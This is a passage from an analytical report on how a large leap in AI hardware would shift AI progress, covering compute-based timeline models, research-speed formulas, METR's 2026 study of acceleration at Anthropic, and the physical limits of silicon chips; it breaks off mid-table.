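Needing a tenth of the compute is roughly the same as having hardware ten times better from the start, so a tenfold leap saves about two years in Davidson's model. In Cotra's, it saves 2.3 years if the requirement is between 10<sup>33</sup> and 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP, and four years if it is between 10<sup>36</sup> and 10<sup>39</sup>. The comparison is rough because Davidson also assumed a wider gap between partial and full automation in the later rows, which gives AI more time to help with research.

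He then ran the model 10,000 times with different assumptions, and repeated the exercise with a median requirement of 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP instead of 10<sup>36</sup>. The median date for full automation moved from 2043 to 2034, again about two years for each factor of ten. Later dates moved much further than earlier ones. The 10% date moved by less than three years, from late 2029 to 2027, while the 80% date moved by 26 years, from 2070 to 2044. The two sets of assumptions may differ in more than their medians, so the lower median requirement may not explain all of these changes.

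Two years saved for each tenfold improvement in hardware is probably an overestimate today. Davidson deliberately used a cautious figure for algorithms, assuming that their efficiency doubled only every 2.5 years. In *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, the slides for his report, he estimated that effective compute had actually grown about tenfold a year over the previous decade. Spending contributed 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, algorithms 0.4 and cheaper computing only 0.1. At those rates, a tenfold leap in hardware would have equalled ten years of ordinary hardware progress but saved only one year.

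In Davidson's model, the saving also depends on how close AI is to automating research when the leap arrives. Ten years before full automation, price-performance and algorithmic efficiency each take about three years to double. In the final year they double every 0.3 and 0.2 years, which together multiplies effective compute about 300-fold. A tenfold leap at that point would save less than five months. An earlier leap would save more, because it would also bring forward the AI systems that speed up research.

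### If growth in compute slows

AI companies may soon be unable to keep increasing their compute as quickly as they have been. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how this would affect METR's time horizons. It assumes that an AI's time horizon depends on its training compute and the quality of its algorithms. It also assumes that algorithms improve only as fast as companies can run experiments, so that compute, rather than the number of researchers, limits progress.

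Compute and time horizons had both grown at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. Given their assumptions, Whitfill and colleagues show that the two growth rates must be proportional:

future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth / past compute growth)

If compute growth slowed from fourfold to twofold a year, compute would double every 12 months instead of every six. Time horizons that had been doubling every seven months would then double every 14.

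One estimate of the delay uses OpenAI's forecast of its spending on compute, reported by The Information, and extends it beyond 2030. On this path, growth in compute slows from about 2028. AI would reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of in 2029 as the trend predicts. At 80% reliability, it would reach that horizon seven years later than the trend predicts. The delay is longer at 80% because AI still has more progress to make when growth slows.

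They tested one part of the theory on two families of language models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family includes models of several sizes trained with much the same methods. Time horizon rose with training compute in nearly a straight line on logarithmic scales, over about four orders of magnitude, but levelled off slightly at the top. If the levelling-off is real, the delays would be longer. For example, a one-week horizon at 50% reliability would arrive seven years late instead of two.

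Whitfill and colleagues found that, with algorithms unchanged, time horizon rises roughly as compute to the power 0.454, so ten times as much training compute makes it 2.8 times as long. That is 1.5 doublings, so a tenfold leap would save an estimated ten or 11 months at the old pace of seven months per doubling, or five months at the recent pace of 3.6 months per doubling.

The saving is larger if companies also use the new hardware for experiments. In the model, algorithms then catch up with the extra compute within months or a few years. Once they have, the full saving is the time that physical compute would have taken to grow by the same factor. If physical compute grows 3.75-fold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a tenfold leap saves 1.7 years. If that growth rate halves, the leap saves 3.5 years. A leap would therefore save the most time during the slowdown that the model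 describes.

The assumption about experiments is open to dispute. When Whitfill and colleagues let researchers contribute as well, halving compute growth still cut the growth of time horizons by about 45%, compared with 50% before. But their model rules out a *software intelligence explosion*, in which AI researchers improve AI software ever faster without more hardware. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes that there is a good chance compute would not slow such an explosion until its late stages. In that case, a slowdown in compute or a leap in hardware would matter much less.

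A slowdown before 2030 is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that compute, investment and energy supply can keep growing at their current rates until then, though a chip shortage or a loss of investor confidence could prevent this.

AI has since moved ahead of the trend used to measure the delays. If horizons double every seven months, a one-month horizon in 2029 implies a one-week horizon about 14 months earlier, in late 2027 or 2028. But according to the report Faisal cites, the best models could already finish tasks that take a person a working week by November 2026. The model may still be right that slower compute growth causes delays, but its dates look too late.

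### From better chips to more compute

*GATE* is Epoch AI's model of how investment in AI makes the economy grow and how that growth pays for more AI. In the model, better software makes every existing chip more useful, while better hardware affects only the chips that companies buy from then on, not the ones they already own.

Having to replace older chips delays the gains from better hardware only slightly when a company's spending is growing quickly, because most of its chips are new. Suppose its spending grows 2.5-fold a year, the computing power a dollar buys ordinarily grows 1.5-fold a year, and its existing stock of computing power shrinks by about 30% a year, as Epoch AI assumes. If a new device offers ten times as much computing power per dollar as ordinary chips, and the company buys only that device, a year later it has about eight times as much computing power as it would have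 had otherwise. With flat spending, it has between five and six times as much.

Rapid expansion is also expensive in *GATE*. A chip factory takes 1.6 to 2.2 years to build, and its equipment is hard to obtain, so Epoch AI assumes that costs rise faster than the square of the rate at which the world adds computing power. In the extreme case where these costs dominate, the formula implies that chips with ten times the price-performance would let the same budget add at most 3.2 times as much computing power.

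That seems too pessimistic for a better chip that existing factories can make, because those factories could add computing power without making more chips. It is more realistic for a device that needs its own factories.

Hardware progress in the model also slows as chips approach a physical limit. If chips could still improve by four orders of magnitude, a tenfold leap would use up one of those four, and later progress would be a quarter slower. A new substrate might avoid this slowdown by raising the limit.

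A device that only runs finished models could still bring the date forward, because models often do better when they compute for longer. In *GATE*, multiplying the compute used for inference by ι has the same effect on ability as multiplying training compute by

ι<sup>1/m</sup>

where m is between about 1 and 2. If m is 2, using 100 times as much compute for inference is worth ten times as much training. A device that made inference 100 times cheaper could therefore save a year at tenfold growth, provided cost was what had stopped companies from letting their models work for longer. The exchange has limits, because a model that is too weak for a task will fail however long it runs. Most single techniques can replace only one or two orders of magnitude of training.

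*GATE* is more useful for understanding these mechanisms than for predicting dates. Epoch AI solves the model by asking how much a planner who wanted the best outcome for everyone would invest. Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* reports that investment in compute could exceed 10% of world GDP, about 50 times the level at the time. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* puts the best level of AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, compared with the $500 billion committed to OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project. Real investors are far more cautious, but if they ever came close to believing the model, they could increase compute 50-fold by spending more, without any new device.

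*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains that *GATE* and Davidson's model both use the method of Cotra's Bio Anchors to estimate how much compute human-level AI requires. Their estimates are therefore uncertain by many orders of magnitude, and we can't use either model to determine whether a particular device would arrive before or after human-level AI.

### When software is the constraint

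A leap in hardware saves no time if companies already have enough computing power and lack only the right method. Human-level AI needs both, so it arrives only when the later of the two is ready. Suppose companies will have enough computing power in 2036 and researchers will find the method in 2035. A 100-fold leap in hardware could bring the first date forward to 2034, but human-level AI would still not arrive until 2035, so the leap would save one year instead of two. If researchers did not find the method until 2040, the leap would save no time.

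Shulman and Sandberg examined this possibility in *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010), starting from the argument by Moravec and others that human-level AI will follow soon after hardware as powerful as the brain becomes cheap. In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a summary of their work, Sandberg writes that critics usually attack the step from hardware to software. Hardware had improved a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science had grown 20-fold, but AI had not improved comparably.

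Sandberg suggested that AI might depend on rare insights that have to come one after another. Ten thousand people working for one year probably can't achieve what a thousand people could in ten years, because each experiment takes time and researchers need its results before they can plan the next.

During that long wait, hardware would keep improving, creating a hardware overhang. When the method arrived, its inventors could immediately run many copies of the AI, or run it much faster than a human thinks. Salamon (2011) emphasized speed, since programs, unlike brains, can move to faster machines. A hardware leap would enlarge the overhang, so although the first human-level AI would arrive on the same date, its inventors could run far more copies of it or run it faster.

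Sandberg concluded that human-level AI would have a gradual effect if it came early and a sudden one if it came late. An early AI would use nearly all the computing power its makers could afford, leaving little for extra copies, so its influence could grow only as fast as hardware did. If AI came late, there would already be enough hardware to run many copies. He thought a late arrival would be more dangerous, because society would have almost no time to prepare after years of disappointing progress.

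Modern training methods weaken this contrast. Suppose a company trains a human-level AI with 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in 100 days, and each copy needs 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second to run, Carlsmith's best guess for the brain. The computers that trained it can run about 116,000 copies at once. Even an early AI that took all the hardware its makers could afford would come with an overhang. If a 100-fold leap in hardware had arrived before the training method did, the same money would buy enough computers to run 11.6 million copies.

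The figures in Davidson's report are much more extreme. He estimated that if training took 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP and running each copy took 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP per second, there would be enough computing power to run about ten trillion copies by the time anyone could train the first.

But the amount of work done may grow more slowly than the number of copies. Sandberg's point about researchers also applies to AI, because a million copies would still have to wait for experiments to finish. Davidson found that the penalty for dividing research among more workers was one of the three assumptions that most affected how long AI would take to go from doing 20% of cognitive tasks to doing all of them. In what he called a wild guess, he supposed that unlimited AI workers with no additional equipment would make hardware research about 100 times faster but raise economic output only sixfold.

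The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that AI could improve itself very quickly. One of his reasons, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper *Against the singularity hypothesis*, is that good ideas become harder to find. The chip industry kept Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014 only by vastly increasing the money and labour it put into research. Extra copies of an AI could supply some of that labour. Thorstad's argument concerns how much those copies would achieve and leaves open whether there would be an overhang.

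Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* is more optimistic about what the copies could do. It argues that soon after AI can replace human AI researchers, companies will be able to run orders of magnitude more AI researchers than there are leading human ones today, and that progress will become much faster as a result. They would not need new hardware for this. A leap in hardware would let them start with more AI researchers, but the intelligence explosion would not depend on it.

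It is also doubtful that a very large overhang could build up unnoticed. Sandberg imagined hardware improving for years while AI remained far below human level. If software instead improves in many small steps, companies will use extra computing power as it becomes available, first for weaker systems and then for stronger ones, as they have with language models since 2020. A new device could still suddenly increase computing capacity, but people would already have AI systems close to human level and some experience of using them.

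## Would faster hardware speed up AI research itself?

Researchers find better algorithms largely by running experiments, so better chips could speed up progress in AI software as well as allow bigger training runs. In a simple model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, ten times as much research compute makes software improve about 2.8 times as fast. Estimates from other models range from no effect to a tenfold speed-up.

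### More experiments or quicker ones

To test an idea for better training, a researcher typically writes some code, waits for chips to become available, trains a small network with and without the change, and compares the results. Better hardware can raise *throughput*, the number of experiments a company can run in a given time, or reduce *latency*, the time each one takes.

Higher throughput is enough to speed up research when experiments don't depend on each other, such as when a team compares 50 versions of a training method. When each experiment builds on the result of the last, only lower latency helps.

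Running more research in parallel also leads to duplication. The economic model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) accounts for this with a "stepping-on-toes" parameter, λ. The pace of progress is proportional to research effort raised to the power λ. If λ is 0.5, a company needs four times the effort to double its pace.

In an appendix to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt agrees that faster computing is better than more parallel computing, but doubts that the difference is huge in practice. He thinks the difference is large for people, because making every employee four times as fast would achieve much more than employing four times as many. He gives no measurements for either judgment.

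### Steps that have to wait for each other

Training consists of a long series of small adjustments. For each one, the network processes a batch of examples, the computer calculates how much each parameter contributed to the errors, and the training program changes the parameters slightly. The next adjustment can't begin until those changes are made, because it starts from the changed parameters. Within each adjustment, the computer must also process the network's layers in order, because each layer needs the output of the one before it.

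Engineers can speed up an adjustment by splitting the batch among many chips, which then have to exchange their results. Suppose an experiment needs 100,000 adjustments, each taking 1.6 seconds of calculation and 0.4 seconds of communication.

| Hardware | Time per adjustment | Whole experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Original chips | 2 seconds | 56 hours |
| Ten times as many chips | 0.56 seconds | 16 hours |
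| Chips that calculate ten times as fast | 0.56 seconds | 16 hours |
| Chips that calculate and communicate ten times as fast | 0.2 seconds | 6 hours |

In this example, buying more chips reduces latency as much as buying faster ones. This works only while the batch is large enough to divide among the chips, and in practice communication tends to take longer as the number of chips grows. Researchers can make the batch larger and adjust the network fewer times, but beyond a certain batch size the network learns very little from the extra examples.

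Reinforcement learning is harder to speed up with more chips. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. At 100 tokens a second, a 50,000-token attempt at a problem takes more than eight minutes. Extra chips let the model make more attempts at once, but they do much less to shorten each one. Over 500 rounds of training, the waiting adds up to almost three days. Chips built for fast inference can reduce that wait.

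Faster chips shorten the time it takes to run experiments but not the time people spend on coding and analysis, so they speed up research more once AI does some of that work. Suppose a researcher needs four days to write the code for an experiment, four to run it and two to study the results. Chips that are four times as fast cut the cycle from ten days to seven, so the researcher completes 1.4 times as many cycles. If AI has already reduced the coding to half a day and the analysis to one day, the same chips cut the cycle from 5.5 days to 2.5, and the researcher completes 2.2 times as many.

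### Greenblatt's model

Greenblatt's formula combines the two main inputs to research:

pace of software progress ∝ labour<sup>0.55</sup> × (research compute)<sup>0.45</sup>

Labour here means how fast the company's staff work, including any help from AI. The exponents add up to 1, so if everyone worked ten times as fast and had ten times as much compute, software would improve ten times as fast. With ten times the compute and no change in labour, software would improve about 2.8 times as fast (10<sup>0.45</sup>).

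The exponents are Greenblatt's best guesses. He finds it somewhat plausible that the exponent for compute is as low as 0.3 or as high as 0.7, which makes a big difference to the results.

| Increase in research compute | Pace if the exponent is 0.3 | Pace if it is 0.45 | Pace if it is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.2× | 1.4× | 1.6× |
| 10× | 2× | 2.8× | 5× |
| 30× | 2.8× | 4.6× | 10.8× |

He intends the formula only for increases of less than about 30-fold, so we can't learn much from it about a device that is 100 times better. The formula also covers only software. Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one-third to growth in training compute. If training compute keeps growing as before, ten times the research compute would make overall AI progress 2/3 × 2.8 + 1/3 = 2.2 times as fast.

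The formula describes the pace of research at one moment and doesn't account for how good ideas tend to get harder to find. After a one-time leap in hardware, researchers would use up the easier ideas sooner, and their pace would then fall back towards the old one.

### When one input cannot replace the other

In Greenblatt's formula, a company can always make up for a shortage of researchers with enough extra compute. This may overstate the value of compute, since more clusters don't help a team that has run out of ideas.

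Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. A more general formula lets it vary:

pace = [0.55 L<sup>r</sup> + 0.45 C<sup>r</sup>]<sup>1/r</sup>, where r = 1 − 1/σ

L and C are labour and research compute, as multiples of their present levels. As σ approaches 1, this formula becomes Greenblatt's. When σ is 0, the scarcer input alone determines the pace. The table shows the effect of increasing compute while labour stays fixed, if the two start in balance.

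| σ | Pace with 2× compute | Pace with 10× compute | Pace with unlimited compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 1× | 1× |
| 0.5 | 1.3× | 1.7× | 1.8× |
| 1 (Greenblatt) | 1.4× | 2.8× | No limit |
| 2 | 1.4× | 3.9× | No limit |

σ hardly affects the value of doubling compute unless it is close to zero. It matters much more for the tenfold or hundredfold gains that developers of new hardware hope for.

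*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) was the first attempt to estimate σ from data. Whitfill and Wu collected figures on research compute, staff and wages at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to see how companies respond when compute becomes cheaper relative to wages. If σ is 2, companies use four times as much compute per researcher when its relative price halves, while if σ is zero, they keep the same mix whatever the price.

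The baseline model treats all research compute alike, and it indicates that compute and labour are strong substitutes. The other model assumes that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the leading AI models of the day. In that model, the elasticity of substitution (σ) is about zero, which means that extra labour can hardly make up for a shortage of compute, or the reverse.

The results can differ this much because leading AI models have grown. Suppose a company gives each researcher 1,000 times as much compute, but a leading AI model also comes to need 1,000 times as much. In the baseline model, the company has shifted heavily towards compute, whereas in the other model each researcher can still run only as many full-sized experiments as before.

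The choice between them depends on how much small experiments reveal about large models. Gundlach and colleagues found that most algorithmic gains since 2012 depended on scale. This favours large experiments, since a researcher who tested the Transformer only on tiny networks would have underestimated it. But Gundlach's team discovered this with small experiments, by training networks of several sizes and extrapolating.

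The data are also weak. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge problems with their measures of research compute and wages. Some of the compute came through partnerships, such as Amazon's investment in Anthropic, and may not have had a normal market price. AI companies pay their staff largely in shares, whose value has risen enormously. The industry has changed so much since 2014 that σ may have changed too.

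Greenblatt thinks the true relationship is closer to his formula than to one with a low σ. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that experts "disagree wildly" about whether AI could rapidly improve its own software, and that new experiments are the way to find out. Whitfill and Wu planned randomized trials to measure σ directly. For instance, researchers could give some teams several times as much compute as others and compare their progress.

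Most of this debate concerns what would happen if AI supplied far more research labour while compute stayed the same. A hardware leap would instead increase compute while labour stayed the same. If σ is near zero, extra compute achieves nothing while researchers are scarce, but it speeds up research in full proportion once AI has made research labour plentiful. A σ near zero would therefore be the strongest evidence against an explosion driven by software alone, but it would also make hardware very valuable once AI did most of the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats human labour and the compute for experiments, inference and training as separate possible bottlenecks. Cheaper chips would ease all of these except the shortage of people.

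### What METR found at Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published the most detailed outside study of research speed at an AI company, Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

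METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of any acceleration was due to AI. The main evidence it could publish comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared the growth in AECI scores since October 2025 with the growth between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Estimate | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
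|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of AECI | 1.9× (95% confidence interval 1.5× to 2.8×) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4× |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2×, though 1.3× or 3× would not surprise it |

Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times the earlier rate, or about two years' worth of progress in one. METR suggested that the lower figure for all developers might mean Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent growth. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

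Including unreleased models changed the main result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos could explain the data from public models alone, with no other change in the rate of progress. That explanation no longer works when the newest internal models are included, and the estimated speed-up rises from about 1.7 to 1.9. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 during 2026.

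METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, and thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life" that it might soon. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year.

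Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and its redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. It said the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR disclosed that one member of its team received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

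AECI covers well-specified tasks, which a computer can usually score, and progress on messier work may have been slower. Anthropic's models are also getting close to full marks on many of the benchmarks, which makes further improvement harder to measure.

METR judged it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July were already past the company's early warning threshold for automated research (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). METR also thought Anthropic's public risk report had understated the acceleration of AI development, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

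Anthropic's policy sets two conditions for "dramatic" acceleration. Overall progress must be twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the cause must plausibly be AI that automates research, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs. Cotra (2026) thinks Anthropic has already met both conditions (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Whether it has met the second depends partly on how much of the speed-up came from research compute.

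### Did AI or extra compute speed up the research?

METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, but Anthropic could still have given its researchers much more compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that the company had a strong incentive to do so. If AI helps researchers produce twice as many ideas that are ready to test, a company that doesn't buy more compute will leave many of them untested.

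Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's formula. Suppose AI makes researchers K times as productive and the company also gives them K times as much compute. The pace of software progress then rises by a factor of

K<sup>0.55</sup> × K<sup>0.45</sup> = K

Measured in doublings, AI's direct help accounts for 55% of the gain and the extra compute for 45%. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the argument, Tadepalli splits METR's 80% in the same proportion. This attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI's direct help and 36% to research compute, leaving 20% for everything else.

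One advantage of his account is that it doesn't require AI to have helped researchers as much. Lifland and colleagues estimated from METR's findings that AI made overall progress 1.7 times as fast. In Greenblatt's model, AI would have to make Anthropic's staff about 3.7 times as fast to achieve that without more research compute. If research compute grew in step with AI's help, making them twice as fast would be enough. Greenblatt guessed that Mythos Preview, an earlier AI model, made them only about 1.55 times as fast, though newer models probably help more.

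Anthropic's employees also describe a shortage of compute. One researcher told METR that they were now limited by ideas and compute rather than code. Another said that people could now "spam 10 ideas" and see what worked. Both remarks are consistent with Anthropic running many more experiments than before. METR did not expect compute for experiments to become a significant bottleneck in the next 12 months, but Tadepalli thinks that is because Anthropic can buy more of it.

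The argument still rests on what a sensible company would do, not on a measurement of Anthropic's research compute. It also assumes that each additional unit of compute costs the same as the last. If compute gets more expensive as a company buys more, the company will buy less, and AI will account for more of the joint gain. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share would reach 80% only if the cost of additional compute rose about 2.5-fold every time Anthropic doubled the amount it used.

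Market prices have not risen nearly that fast. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reported in May that the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen by about 30% that year. Yet Anthropic's compute spending was on course to double in one quarter, from about $3 billion to $6 billion. The true cost of research compute could have risen more than the market price, because chips that run experiments can't serve paying customers at the same time. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, so turning customers away would have been expensive.

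The result is also sensitive to the exponents. If labour's exponent is 0.7, which Greenblatt considers somewhat plausible, AI's share of the whole acceleration rises from 44% to 56%, contradicting Tadepalli's headline claim that it is less than half. Tadepalli argues that labour's exponent is more likely to be below 0.55 than above it, because AI companies spend less on staff than on research compute and presumably spend more on whatever contributes more.

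Perhaps Anthropic couldn't obtain or reassign chips quickly enough. For AI to account for 80% of the joint gain, the company's increase in research compute, measured in doublings, would have to be less than a third of the ideal. Tadepalli finds this hard to believe because the company has had a year to adjust.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a cause. Suppose AI doubles researchers' productivity and the company responds by doubling their compute, so that research goes twice as fast. The company would not have bought the extra compute without AI, so METR could reasonably credit AI with the whole gain. But if a regulator had blocked the purchase, research would have gone only 1.5 times as fast. Tadepalli's way of dividing the credit is more useful for judging hardware, because it shows how much of the gain depended on the extra compute.

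### How companies divide their compute

AI companies publish little about how much of their compute goes to experiments. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, about $5 billion of it on research and training and $2 billion on serving users. The final training runs of released models accounted for less than half of the $5 billion, so most of OpenAI's compute went to experiments and other development work.

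The proportions may be very different now, because far more people and businesses pay to use AI. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. Spending had more than tripled in six months, whereas fourfold annual growth would only have doubled it. Since METR found that training compute had not grown unusually fast, most of the unusual growth in spending probably came from serving customers, running experiments or both. The total doesn't separate these uses, so it can't settle the disagreement between METR and Tadepalli.

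Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three things the public should be able to track. The company plans to let independent evaluators monitor such figures. But during METR's assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between making models more capable and making them safer.

How much a specialized device could speed up research depends partly on how a company divides its compute. Suppose new hardware makes serving users ten times cheaper but can't run experiments. With OpenAI's 2024 budget and no increase in demand, it would free $1.8 billion of the $2 billion spent on serving users. Moving that money to research would raise the research and training budget from $5 billion to $6.8 billion. If research compute rose in the same proportion, research would go only about 15%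 faster, according to Greenblatt's formula. The gain would be larger if the device could also generate the attempts that reinforcement learning needs.

### What a tenfold leap would do

Suppose research compute becomes ten times cheaper, the budget stays the same and the company can replace its old chips at once. The table starts from Genewein and colleagues' growth rates, with algorithms improving threefold a year. The last column leaves out the one-time gain from a bigger training run.

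| How research works | Pace of software progress | Overall AI progress in one year, at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's formula | 2.8× | 1.8 years |
| Compute and labour are good substitutes (σ = 2) | 3.9× | 2.3 years |
| Neither can replace the other, and researchers are scarce | 1× | 1 year |
| Neither can replace the other, and experiments are scarce | Up to 10× | Up to 5 years |

By Greenblatt's formula, a speed-up that lasted a year would save about ten months, on top of the year that a tenfold leap saves by allowing bigger training runs. How long the speed-up would last depends on how quickly ideas become harder to find, which nobody has measured well.

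If experiments have to be nearly as large as the leading models, a company can't fully benefit from both larger models and faster research. If it uses the new hardware to make its leading models ten times larger, each full-sized experiment will also need ten times as much compute, so its researchers won't be able to run more experiments than before. To speed up research, it would have to keep its models smaller than the hardware allowed.

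Faster hardware would matter more if AI did nearly all the research, because the AI researchers would run on the same chips as the experiments. Ten times as much compute would then run ten times as many AI researchers and ten times as many experiments. Progress could be up to ten times as fast, less whatever the researchers lost by duplicating each other's work. Until then, extra AI workers would still have to wait for people to do the tasks AI can't.

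A company growing as fast as Anthropic might not wait for a new device. If its spending on research compute grows fourfold a year, like its total compute spending, that spending will be ten times as high in about 20 months, even if chips do not improve.

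## How much further can ordinary chips go?

Ordinary silicon chips could keep getting more energy-efficient at their recent pace until the late 2030s, when they would reach a physical limit. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that the work the best accelerators do per joule doubles about every two years. If that continues, a new device that reaches AI companies in 2031 will compete with chips about five times as efficient as today's, and one that arrives in 2036 will compete with chips nearly 30 times as efficient.

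### Where the gains came from

Nvidia increased the speed of a single GPU about 5,000-fold between 2012 and 2024. Bill Dally, the company's chief scientist, split the gain into five factors whose product is 4,800 in *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (2024).

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter numbers (from 32 bits to 4) | 32× | 41% |
| Instructions that do more work at once | 12.5× | 30% |
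| Smaller transistors | 3× | 13% |
| Skipping multiplications by zero | 2× | 8% |
| Two pieces of silicon sold as one GPU | 2× | 8% |

Smaller transistors contributed surprisingly little. Dally (2026), in his *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* talk, points out that the spacing of the wires on Nvidia's chips shrank by slightly less than a factor of three. The names of the manufacturing processes went from "28 nanometre" to "4 nanometre", which misleadingly suggests a sevenfold gain.

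Shorter numbers helped the most. A multiplier combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other, so halving the length of both cuts the energy of a multiplication to about a quarter. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so Nvidia's 4-bit format gives every group of 16 numbers a shared scale. The software also clips the few extreme values in a network so that it can represent the common ones more precisely. Dally estimates that clipping makes four bits almost as accurate as six.

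The second factor came from dedicated matrix units. On an older manufacturing process, fetching and decoding one instruction took about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while the multiplication and addition took only 1.5. Nvidia's first matrix instruction did 128 operations at once, using 110 picojoules for the arithmetic and the same 30 for fetching and decoding.

Little more can be gained from this source, since the overhead on current GPUs is only about 11%. Doubling the silicon makes a GPU faster, but it also costs more and uses more power. Skipping zeros helps less than it used to. Nvidia's newest GPU is rated at 50 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second with it and 35 × 10<sup>15</sup> without it, so it makes the chip about 1.4 times as fast.

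Dally expects number formats to become harder to improve, though he thinks they can go well below four bits. Two-bit numbers could in principle make multiplication another four times more efficient, if networks still worked well with them. In 2024 he predicted another tenfold gain in efficiency from better formats, skipping zeros and moving less data, compared with a 1,250-fold gain over the previous 12 years.

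### Moving a number costs more than multiplying it

Dally's factors cover only arithmetic, but a chip must also fetch numbers from memory before it can multiply them. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimate in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* that one 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 picojoules. Reading one bit from a separate memory chip takes about 5 picojoules, so fetching a 16-bit number takes about 80, more than 500 times the energy of one operation on it.

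Engineers call this problem the *memory wall*. It comes mostly from distance, because driving a signal along a wire takes far more energy than reading the memory cell at the end of it. Dally's rule of thumb for older chips is that reading a word takes about 5 picojoules from a small memory next to the arithmetic unit, 50 from a large memory spread across the chip, and ten times that from another chip.

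Accelerators reduce the energy needed to fetch data by using high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted right beside the processor. *RPU* (2026) cites 3.44 picojoules per bit for a recent version called HBM3e, compared with the 20 to 40 that *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives for an older generation of chips. At that rate, fetching a 16-bit number from HBM3e takes 55 picojoules, which is still about 370 times the energy of the calculation.

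The chip can spread this cost by using each number many times once it has arrived. If it uses a number n times, the energy in picojoules is

energy per operation = 0.15 + 55/n

At n = 370, fetching parameters and calculating with them use equal resources. Training reaches high values of n easily because the network processes many tokens at once with the same parameters. Writing an answer for one user is the worst case, since the chip has to fetch each parameter the network uses again for every token. Companies therefore serve many users together, which makes each user wait longer.

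Estimates of how much energy memory uses differ widely for this reason. *Any-Rate* (2026) calculates that when a small model writes for one user, arithmetic uses at most 0.2% of the energy and reading bits uses the rest. *Upright DRAM on Logic* (2026) estimates that memory in a data-centre accelerator draws at most 33% of the power while the model writes, and 6% in a test that consists mostly of reading a long prompt. This second calculation assumes the processor draws full power even while much of it is idle. Dally reports that arithmetic took most of the energy in an experimental accelerator that Nvidia built to reuse data as much as possible.

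Ordinary memory still has room to improve. A model often needs HBM for its speed but fills only a small part of it, so *RPU* proposes stacks that hold less data but can be read just as fast. In simulation they use 2.4 times less energy per bit, though each gigabyte costs 1.8 times as much.

### The chips on sale in 2026

The table gives the makers' own figures for 4-bit arithmetic. The last column, calculated from the others, shows how many times a chip must use each number it reads to keep its arithmetic units busy.

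| Chip | Announced or on sale | Operations per second | Memory | Memory speed | Uses needed per number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
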